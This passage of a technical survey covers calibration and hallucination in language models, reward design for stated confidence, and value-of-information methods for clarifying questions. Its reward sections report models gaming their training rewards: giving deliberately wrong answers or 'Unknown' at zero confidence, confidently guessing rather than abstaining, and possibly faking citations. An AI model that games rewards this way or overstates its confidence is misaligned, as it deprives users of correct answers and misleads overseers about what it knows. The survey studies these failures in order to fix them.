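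Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, measures a model's doubt by how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. The builder groups the answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups. In the Paris example, the entropy falls from 1.49 bits over the three wordings to 0.72 bits over the two cities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where this would work well. DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and gave three different wrong dates. But the method requires perhaps ten full answers to each question. It also misses a misconception that the model repeats every time, because the entropy is then zero, just as an ensemble misses an error when all its members learned the same shortcut.

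The last option is to have the model write its confidence as a percentage. This adds only a few tokens, works with any model and is easy for a user to read. Without training, the percentages are usually much too high. In Damani and colleagues' tests, the untrained model got 39.7% of its answers right with a calibration error of 0.53, which implies an average stated confidence of about 93%.

### What post-training did to calibration

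Developers first train a language model to predict text using log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. They then post-train it, often by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce answers that earn high rewards. OpenAI's plots of GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated before post-training and much less so afterward. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the percentages post-trained models stated were better calibrated than their token probabilities, which is one reason later work has concentrated on stated confidence.

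The usual reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that Damani and colleagues trained this way got 63.0% of answers right, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that gave 100% confidence every time would have the same calibration error and AUROC. On six other tasks, the training hardly changed accuracy but raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46.

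### Why right-or-wrong rewards teach guessing

If a guess is right with probability *p*, its expected reward is *p*, and declining to answer earns 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, and a correct answer earns the same reward whether it was a lucky guess or well-founded.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the expected reward for answering is

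*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty at 75% as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.

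Training with such a penalty can also leave the model stuck declining to answer. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples several answers to each question and rewards each one relative to the others. If the model declines in every sample, all the rewards are 0, so training doesn't push it towards attempting an answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse and notes that several earlier projects had run into an "abstention trap" or vanishing gradients.

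### Where hallucinations come from

Kalai and colleagues use the guessing argument to explain why hallucinations (plausible falsehoods stated with confidence) survive post-training. They give a separate argument for why pretraining produces them, even from error-free text.

Divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Test this classifier on an equal mixture of training statements and random errors. Then

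rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where δ is the difference between how often the model and the training text produce statements above the threshold. For a birthday that never appeared in training, no classifier can tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so its error rate is near one half and the bound is near 1.

A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid errors, but its δ would be large. Pretraining keeps δ small, because if the model produced high-probability statements too often or too rarely, rescaling their probabilities would lower its loss. In this sense, calibration to the training text leads to errors. The share of facts that appear only once can be used to estimate how many errors to expect. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of those in a fresh sample of similar text will be new.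 A pretrained model that supplies dates as often as that text does will get nearly all the new birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucination on the tests developers use to compare models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer. They do not conclude that hallucination is inevitable, because a program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

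### Replies and tests of the argument

*Innovation* (2026) points out a limit of the 2024 theory that Kalai and colleagues built on. In that theory, a fact is whatever the source of the training text might contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" if it makes a true statement that is absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 version avoids this problem by dividing statements into valid ones and errors, but it takes that division as given.

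*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) applies the guessing argument to reinforcement learning. Developers often train models on the same kinds of questions that benchmarks use and give no reward for declining to answer. According to the paper, the argument is stronger for multiple-choice questions than for open ones. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 on average, whereas a random guess at a birthday earns less than 0.003, so training has very few correct guesses to reinforce.

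A model may also hallucinate because it cannot retrieve the fact, whatever its incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them experimentally. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer, because the model is about equally unable to answer both kinds but the honest response for each is different.

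In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also tested four frontier models on 4,326 short factual questions. They tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares the answers, and declines if they are inconsistent. The error rates below follow from the scores they report with no penalty and with a penalty of 1.

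| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's errors by two-thirds, yet a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank GPT-5 lower with the safeguard than without it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the question itself. With open rubrics, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. The result at a penalty of zero is less informative, because for that case they changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers instead of declining.

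Stating the penalty helped even without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty. *I-CALM* (2026) also encourages abstention at the time of use, without changing the model's weights.

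New benchmarks may take years to replace the old ones, but developers can change their own training rewards without waiting for anyone else.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model give an answer and a confidence *q*. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence:

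*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)², where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% loses only 0.01. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The best report is therefore *q* = *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, two candidate answers with a 60% and a 30% chance of being right have expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.09.

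The correctness term is essential. With the squared error alone, the best expected reward is −*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 0 when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model could therefore always get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

Log loss has the same weakness even with the correctness term. An honest report then earns an expected

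*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.2, this is 0.2 − 0.32 − 0.18, or about −0.30. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose. An honest attempt has a higher expected reward only when *p* is above about 0.65. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper scoring rules can avoid this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough, but log loss is unbounded.

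Log loss causes no such trouble in ordinary training, where the model can't influence which outcome it is scored on because the label is fixed. This suggests a simpler design for tasks with a short list of possible answers. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) train a model to give each option a probability and apply proper scoring rules directly to those probabilities. One example task is choosing which office should handle a court letter. Their first model trained on real documents agreed with an existing language-model classifier on 91% of new documents, but this doesn't show how often either was right.

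### Results in and out of domain

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The table compares RLCR with the untrained model, with right-or-wrong training, and with a second language model trained to judge the first one's answers. The last three columns are averages over six tasks the models had not trained on.

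| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

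RLCR nearly removed the calibration error on the task it was trained on, but lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall. A model that always stated 62% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235 on that task, compared with RLCR's 0.21. On other tasks, RLCR's calibration error was half the untrained model's, but still too large for a user to take a stated 90% literally.

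Training on mathematics gave less clear results. RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, but the separate judge did equally well and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. On other tasks, the calibration error was 0.25 after RLCR and 0.49 after right-or-wrong training. Giving the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before RLCR lowered the error on those tasks to 0.18, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

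RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When Damani and colleagues removed this analysis from the HotpotQA model at test time, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to write such an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore matters much more than the prompt, and a builder who needs short answers can leave the analysis out.

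### Comparing reward functions

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models really learn to give wrong answers on purpose. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed and on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, after training with different rewards.

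| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Squared error alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the squared error makes the expected reward for an honest attempt 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. As expected, the model lost proportionally more accuracy on hard HotpotQA questions than on easy ones. Some models had learned to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But the doubled penalty did almost no harm on another set of mathematics problems, even on hard ones that the model usually got wrong, so testing a reward on one dataset may not reveal that it is unsafe.

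Tan and colleagues also give a general test for a safe reward. Let *f*(*q*) be the reward for a right answer at confidence *q*, and *g*(*q*) the reward for a wrong one. Three conditions are together sufficient:

- *f*′(*q*)/(*q* − 1) equals *g*′(*q*)/*q* at every *q*, which makes the honest report a stationary point of the expected reward;
- this common value is negative, which makes that point a maximum;
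- as *q* approaches 0, *f* is at least as large as *g*, so that a wrong answer never pays more than a right one.

For RLCR the common value is −2, and both rewards start at 0.

They show that every safe reward is equivalent to a mixture of the exams with error penalties described above, plus a constant for right answers and another for wrong ones. For RLCR, the threshold *t* of the exam is drawn at random with probability density 2(1 − *t*). The model's stated confidence *q* determines in advance which exams it takes: if *q* is above *t*, its answer counts, and otherwise it has declined. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns 2*q* − *q*² and a wrong one −*q*², as in RLCR.

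Changing how often each threshold comes up makes the trained model lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence. If all thresholds are equally likely, a wrong answer at nearly 100% confidence has an enormous penalty, so overstating confidence is penalised more heavily than understating it. In most of the experiments, the models leaned in the predicted direction. However, this reward reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems to 33%, although it is safe according to the theory. The theory describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach.

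### Adding confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, try to reduce the overconfidence that RLCR leaves on unfamiliar tasks. Their model states one confidence *q* in its answer and another, *r*, in its reasoning. They start from the RLCR reward and subtract

- λ₁(*q* − *r*)² if the answer is right;
- λ₂*r*² if the answer is wrong.

After training on mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.16 and an accuracy of 47.3% on six other benchmarks, compared with 0.20 and 46.0% for RLCR. For a newer 8-billion-parameter model, calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.17.

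With the added terms, an honest report also no longer earns the most reward. If both weights are 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model maximises its expected reward by stating 40% for the answer and 20% for the reasoning. The reward thus pushes stated confidence below the true probability, which will improve calibration if the model is otherwise overconfident. The 7-billion-parameter model's results are consistent with this explanation, since its AUROC on the other benchmarks was 0.54 with either method. The larger model's AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69, so the reasoning confidence may have helped it separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration was slightly better still when Lee and Lee used only the penalty for wrong answers, and no better than with RLCR when they used only the term for right answers.

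A single confidence figure also doesn't show which other answers are plausible. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give several answers, each with its own confidence, such as tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The reward counts the correct answers and subtracts the average squared error of the confidences. In a test on medical diagnosis with three answers per case, the model found more correct diagnoses than an RLCR model sampled three times, and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But its first answer was correct less often, in 43% of cases instead of 55%. The method is therefore more useful to a doctor choosing which tests to order than to a user who will read only the first answer.

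### Frontier models in 2026

These training experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Tests of much larger commercial models show how far users can rely on the percentages those models state, but can't show which reward produced their behaviour.

The results vary greatly with the task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to find answers in documents and state their confidence. When the evidence was easy to find, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90% or more. Its average confidence in these was 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. This gap is more than four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition and mildly overconfident when other material obscured the evidence.

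*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports calibration on a different task, telling AI-generated portraits from real ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, while Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. Most of the models the researchers had tested a month earlier were overconfident, one of them by 29 points. Developers can't assume that a model that is well calibrated on one task will be well calibrated on another.

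*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested models on a private set of multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and was consistently underconfident, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Two models beat the only human tester, but one person is a weak baseline. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, though newer models were not always better calibrated.

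Models also differ in how readily they decline to answer. Live in the Future, a secondary source, reports that GPT-5.5 correctly answered a record 57% of questions on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis. But when it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. If these figures are right, a model can be highly accurate and still rarely abstain when it should, as the guessing argument predicts.

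### Self-knowledge or cues in the question

A model could state accurate confidence without any access to its own knowledge. Questions about obscure people are harder than questions about famous ones, so a model could learn to lower its confidence whenever it sees an unfamiliar name. The cue is even plainer in HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, where a model only has to notice that the text doesn't mention the subject of the question.

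One way to distinguish these explanations is to test whether a separate model can predict the model's errors equally well. Damani and colleagues trained such a judge, although it started from the same pretrained model and could read the question, reasoning and answer. On familiar tasks, the judge did about as well as RLCR, or better, so the confidence there requires no special self-knowledge. On unfamiliar tasks, the model trained on HotpotQA ranked its own answers better than the judge did, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.58. Damani and colleagues suggest that the model may draw on internal signals the judge lacks, that writing about uncertainty may help, or that reinforcement learning may teach a more robust skill because the model's accuracy keeps changing during training.

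They also found evidence against a consistent internal estimate. They sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidences of the distinct answers. When only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar tasks. A model might state 80% for one answer and 60% for a contradictory one, depending on which line of reasoning it had just written.

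Open research problems allow a stricter test, because the model can't have memorised whether a solution exists. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. They excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. The AUROC was 0.714, which means that a conjecture the model settled had a higher stated probability than one it didn't settle about 71% of the time. That is fairly good, given that the model had already left out the problems it considered hardest. But a mathematician who knew the field might also have predicted which conjectures would be easier, and without that comparison the result doesn't show that the model knows its own abilities.

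Confidence based on how hard a question looks can mislead under distribution shift, when a question may look easy but be hard, or the reverse, though it may still be useful for familiar questions. A builder can check for this reliance by training a small classifier to predict the model's errors from the questions alone. If the model's stated confidence ranks its answers no better than the classifier does, it probably adds little beyond the cues in the questions, and the builder should test it on questions where those cues mislead.

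## How to decide whether to ask, answer or decline

When an agent has a 70% chance of being right, whether it should ask a question before acting also depends on how bad a mistake would be, how much an answer would help, and how much of someone's time the question would take.

### The value of an answer

The value of information is how much better the agent expects to act after an answer than before it, less the cost of asking:

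(best expected reward after the answer, averaged over the possible answers) − (best expected reward now) − (cost of asking).

Suppose a user tells an office assistant to send a report to Sam, but the company has one Sam in accounts and another in sales. From the conversation so far, the assistant estimates a 70% probability that the user means the Sam in accounts and 30% that the user means the one in sales. Sending the report to the right person has a reward of 1, and sending it to the wrong one has a reward of −2. If the assistant acts now, it should choose accounts, for an expected reward of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. A perfect answer from the user would guarantee a reward of 1, so asking could add up to 0.9. If the probabilities were 95% and 5%, acting now would have an expected reward of 0.85, and a perfect answer would add only 0.15. If interrupting the user reduces the reward by 0.2,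 the assistant should ask in the first case and act in the second.

The assistant can also decline, which is worth 0. Acting on a reading that is correct with probability *p* is worth 3*p* − 2, which is positive only when *p* is above two-thirds, the same threshold as in an exam that deducts 2 points for an error. If the two readings have probabilities of 60% and 40%, an assistant with nobody to ask should not send the report.

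### Fallible and costly labellers

Most of the methods in earlier sections assume one labeller who always answers, is always right and charges the same for every label. An extension called proactive learning drops these assumptions and chooses the labeller together with the query.

If the user is away, the assistant might ask a colleague who is right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the original probabilities of 70% and 30% become about 90% and 10% if the colleague picks the likelier option, and about 37% and 63% if the colleague picks the other.

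| Colleague's answer | Probability of this answer | Chance that it is right | Expected reward for following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 0.62 | 90% | 0.71 |
| Sales | 0.38 | 63% | −0.11 |

The average reward is 0.4, so the colleague's answer is worth 0.3, a third as much as a perfect one. If the assistant declines whenever the colleague says "sales", the value rises to 0.34.

A question is worth asking only if some possible answer would change what the agent does. If the assistant starts with a probability of 95% for accounts and 5% for sales, asking the same colleague has no value. Even if the colleague said "sales", the probability of accounts would still be 83%, so the assistant would send the report to accounts.

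Asking a second colleague who is also right 80% of the time adds 0.19 in the original case if the two colleagues make mistakes independently. If they always make the same mistakes, the second answer adds nothing.

The choice of labeller also depends on price and availability. An expert who is always right and costs 0.5 gives a net gain of 0.4, compared with 0.25 for a colleague who costs 0.05. But if the expert replies only half the time and charges whether or not they reply, the net gain falls to −0.05, and the assistant should ask the colleague instead.

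### Why the most informative question may not be the most valuable

Suppose the assistant also doesn't know why Sam wants the report, and four reasons are equally likely. Asking about the reason would provide 2 bits, while asking which Sam is meant would provide 0.88. A learner that maximises information gain would therefore ask about the reason, even though the report goes to the same person whatever the reason is.

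A question can be valuable even when uncertainty is low. If there is a 1% chance that a report contains confidential data, the uncertainty is only 0.08 bits. But if a leak has a utility of −100 and sending a safe report has a utility of 1, sending the report unchecked has an expected utility of −0.01, so an assistant that can't ask should decline, for a utility of 0. With a perfect answer, it could send the report in the 99% of cases where it is safe, so the answer is worth 0.99.

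EPIG, the score that counts only information about future predictions, removes some of this mismatch. The value of information removes more of it by counting only information that would improve a decision. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that information gain is the special case in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the agent assigns to the user's true intention. That reward grows whenever the agent becomes more certain, no matter what it becomes more certain about.

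They also restate a classic proof that a free answer can't make an agent worse off on average. A coherent agent's beliefs after an answer average out to its current beliefs, so if it took the same action whatever the answer, its expected reward would stay the same. It can only gain by switching when an answer favours another action. The proof assumes that the agent finds the best action each time, whereas a language model can only consider a few proposals. If each of *K* proposals has a probability of at least 1 − δ of being within ε of the best reward, and rewards span a range *D*, the average shortfall is at most

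ε + (*D* − ε)δ^*K*.

For a range of 1, an ε of 0.05 and a δ of 0.5, this is 0.525 with one proposal and 0.08 with five, so an agent that considers only one action may waste a good answer.

### When people ask

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people weigh uncertainty against cost in this way. In the first experiment, 125 people chose replies in scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender could list everything, list only soft drinks or only cocktails, or ask what the customer wanted. The researchers varied the menu's length and whether the customer's likely preference was clear.

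Their model makes asking more likely as expected regret rises. Expected regret is the gap between the reward for the best available action and the reward with full information, so it equals the value of a perfect answer before subtracting any penalty for asking. Suppose the right short list of drinks is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and a full list 1 minus the effort of reciting it. If both kinds of drink are equally likely and the effort is 0.2, the bartender should recite everything, and the regret is 0.2. If the menu is longer and the effort is 0.7, a short list is better, but its regret is 0.5. When one kind of drink is 95% likely, the regret is only 0.05 for either menu.

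People's choices followed this pattern. With a long menu, they asked more often when the preference was unclear. With a short menu, they listed every option instead, and uncertainty had no reliable effect on how often they asked.

The second experiment, with 120 people, used instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. People rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask, on a 100-point scale, when there were two cabinets instead of one. A third cabinet made no further difference, although it raises the chance of opening the wrong one from a half to two-thirds. More serious mistakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised the ratings by only about 4 points. People in this experiment seemed closer to following a simple rule of asking whenever they were unsure than to carefully calculating the value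 of asking. They were also rating imagined situations, in which asking took no real effort.

### How a language model can estimate the value of a question

The office assistant had a short list of readings with known probabilities. A language model has to produce its own list. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, does this without extra training:

1. The model writes five interpretations of the request and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing by the total turns the scores into weights.
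2. It proposes five clarifying questions.
3. For each question, it simulates the user's reply under each interpretation, updates the weights and drafts an answer to the original request.
4. It scores the drafts against the interpretations and subtracts a cost for long messages. The agent asks the best question only if the result exceeds the estimated value of answering now.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it on CondAmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions in which each possible meaning has its own answer. The language model GPT-4o-mini both played the user and graded the final answers from 0 to 1. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that also served as REVOIR's simulator:

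| Method | Questions per conversation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| Asking until uncertainty falls below a threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Information gain, smallest budget | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Information gain, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Prompting the model to reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 |
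| The same, choosing the best of 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Answering with the correct answer in view | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR did as well with two questions as the information-gain version did with nine, because that version kept asking after further certainty had stopped improving the answer. But with a budget that led to 4.0 questions, REVOIR scored 0.544, almost the same as simple prompting with 3.8 questions. Its accuracy advantage over simple prompting was clearer with larger models.

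Asking is also less valuable when the user can easily correct a mistake. If having to recall and resend a misdirected report lowers the value of the outcome by only 0.2, guessing accounts is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. Asking first lowers the value by 0.1, to 0.9, so the assistant should guess. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed the simulated user to correct answers, REVOIR was the only method that needed less help from the user, counting both questions and corrections. The information-gain version's best score was slightly higher, 0.58 against 0.57, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR.

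The second test, ADAPT, has an agent prepare meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Even an agent that always asked scored about 6 points lower than REVOIR, so asking many questions did not guarantee that an agent used the answers well.

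More reasoning didn't replace this calculation. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, it asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above "low", and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other reasoning models and suggest that the extra reasoning goes into composing an answer.

All of these users were simulated. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the grader in 41 of 57, so score differences of 0.01 or 0.02 deserve little weight. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it could miss a question whose benefit depends on a follow-up.

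### Choosing questions by how much models disagree

REVOIR simulates several conversations before each decision, which takes a lot of computation. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) does similar work once, while preparing training data, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model to decide in a single pass.

One method for finding out whether a request needs clarification has five different language models answer it, then computes the semantic entropy of the answers, which is higher the more they differ in meaning. The request counts as ambiguous if the entropy is at least 0.45. One differing answer out of five is enough, since it gives an entropy of 0.50 with natural logarithms. Another model separately judges whether the request lacks essential information, and a further model settles any conflict.

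For each ambiguous request, a model writes three candidate questions and a simulated reply to each. The five models then answer the request again given each reply, and the question that most reduces the entropy of their answers becomes the training example. If the answers to "Recommend some coffee shops" split three to two at first (0.67) and all agree once the user names a city (0), the question about the city reduces the entropy by 0.67. Because CLAIM measures uncertainty about the answer instead of the user's intention, it would give no weight to asking why Sam wants the report. But it treats all differences between answers as equally important.

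Yang and colleagues trained on about 10,000 examples of this kind and compared the result with ClariLM, an earlier model that used about 120,000.

| Test set | Correct on whether to ask: ClariLM | Correct on whether to ask: CLAIM | Right subject of question: ClariLM | Right subject of question: CLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM's own test | 81.3% | 81.9% | 52.5% | 56.8% |
| IN3 | 89.7% | 87.0% | 66.3% | 63.2% |
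| CLAMBER | 64.2% | 65.2% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

The strongest evidence for selection by information gain is a comparison that removed only that step. Before reinforcement learning, the model asked about the right subject in 55.2%, 71.6% and 62.3% of cases on the three tests. Without the selection step, these figures fell to 43.1%, 50.5% and 45.0%, while accuracy in deciding whether to ask fell by less than 5 points. The tests check whether a question matches the missing information in the dataset but don't measure how much the reply would have improved the final answer.

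Disagreement between models also doesn't always mean the user can help. Five models might give five different birthdays for an obscure person because none of them has learned the right one, and the user presumably doesn't know it either. The separate judgement of whether the request is complete should remove some of these cases.

### Distilling a Bayesian questioner

For some tasks, a conventional program can track the possible hypotheses and calculate, exactly or approximately, which question is most informative. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) used such programs as teachers for Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks. One was to work out three hidden logic circuits by testing 18 of their 24 possible inputs. Another was to recommend a film after ten questions about which of two films the user preferred. The third was to guess a secret word from a list of 40, with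 feedback on each letter.

Each teacher kept a probability distribution over the hypotheses and asked the question with the highest information gain. Li and colleagues trained one set of students to copy only the teacher's questions and final decisions. Another set also learned to write down the teacher's current beliefs before each step.

| Task | Untrained model | Student copying actions | Student also writing beliefs | Teacher |
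|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits, all three solved | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Films, best one recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Secret word, average guesses | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Asking good questions and using the answers were separate skills. When Li and colleagues gave the teacher's questions to the student that copied only actions on the film task, it still chose poorly. A separate Bayesian calculation on the student's own questions and answers recovered much of the teacher's success, so the student had gathered useful information but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. In the circuits task, the answers were part of the solution, and writing down beliefs made almost no difference.

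The choice of questions mattered too. When the teacher asked random questions, the student that copied its actions solved 50% of the circuit puzzles instead of 92%. When the teacher was a 70-billion-parameter language model, the student solved none.

The skill did not transfer to new tasks. Students trained on any two of the three tasks did no better than the untrained model on the third, and in one case did worse. They had learned procedures for particular puzzles rather than a general ability to seek information. Li and colleagues ran only one training seed per condition, but the skill failed to transfer whichever task was left out. Someone must also define the possible hypotheses in advance, which can rarely be done for requests from real users.

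Knowing when to ask may transfer more easily between versions of the same task. In *StreamDuo*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to commentate on one video game and tested it on ten others. When the model doesn't recognise a character, it can send the current pictures to a second model, which searches the game's wiki and replies two seconds later. To create training labels, they measured how much an ideal reply would raise the probability that the model gives to the human commentator's words. They marked a moment as worth a question only if that probability rose by a factor of more than *e*, about 2.7. It doesn't rise that much when the model can already identify the character, or when the commentator makes a remark about tactics that no wiki could supply.

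On the new games, the model named 11.6% of the characters, places and items that the human commentators mentioned, compared with 8.2% for an earlier design trained on the same data. The share of wrong names carried over from the training game fell from 9.9% to 1.0%. The second model can make labelling errors, so Gao and colleagues also included wrong and incomplete replies in training. They changed several things at once, so the gain can't all be credited to better timing of the questions.

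### Incentives to ask

An agent that earns 1 for every finished task, whether or not the result suits the user, gains nothing by asking which of two Sams should get the report, and any delay makes asking worse than guessing. If the reward depends on reaching the right Sam, guessing earns 0.7 on average and asking first raises this to 1. But the agent can learn that asking helps only if its training includes ambiguous requests and someone to answer its questions. Training on fully specified problems includes neither, which may be one reason why reasoning models ask so few questions.

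Rewarding questions directly creates the opposite problem. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to help with professional writing tasks. They hid the recommended procedure and the required format, and let the model ask a simulated user up to five questions. Each question earned a reward of 1 if its answer drew on any hidden sentence and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o then wrote the document from the conversation, and a judge checked what share of the requirements the document met.

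Training raised this share from 0.50 to 0.65. It rose much more in the humanities, from 0.45 to 0.71, than in technology, from 0.48 to 0.53. People also preferred the trained model's questions to those of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Questions that bring out unstated requirements can be worth the user's time.

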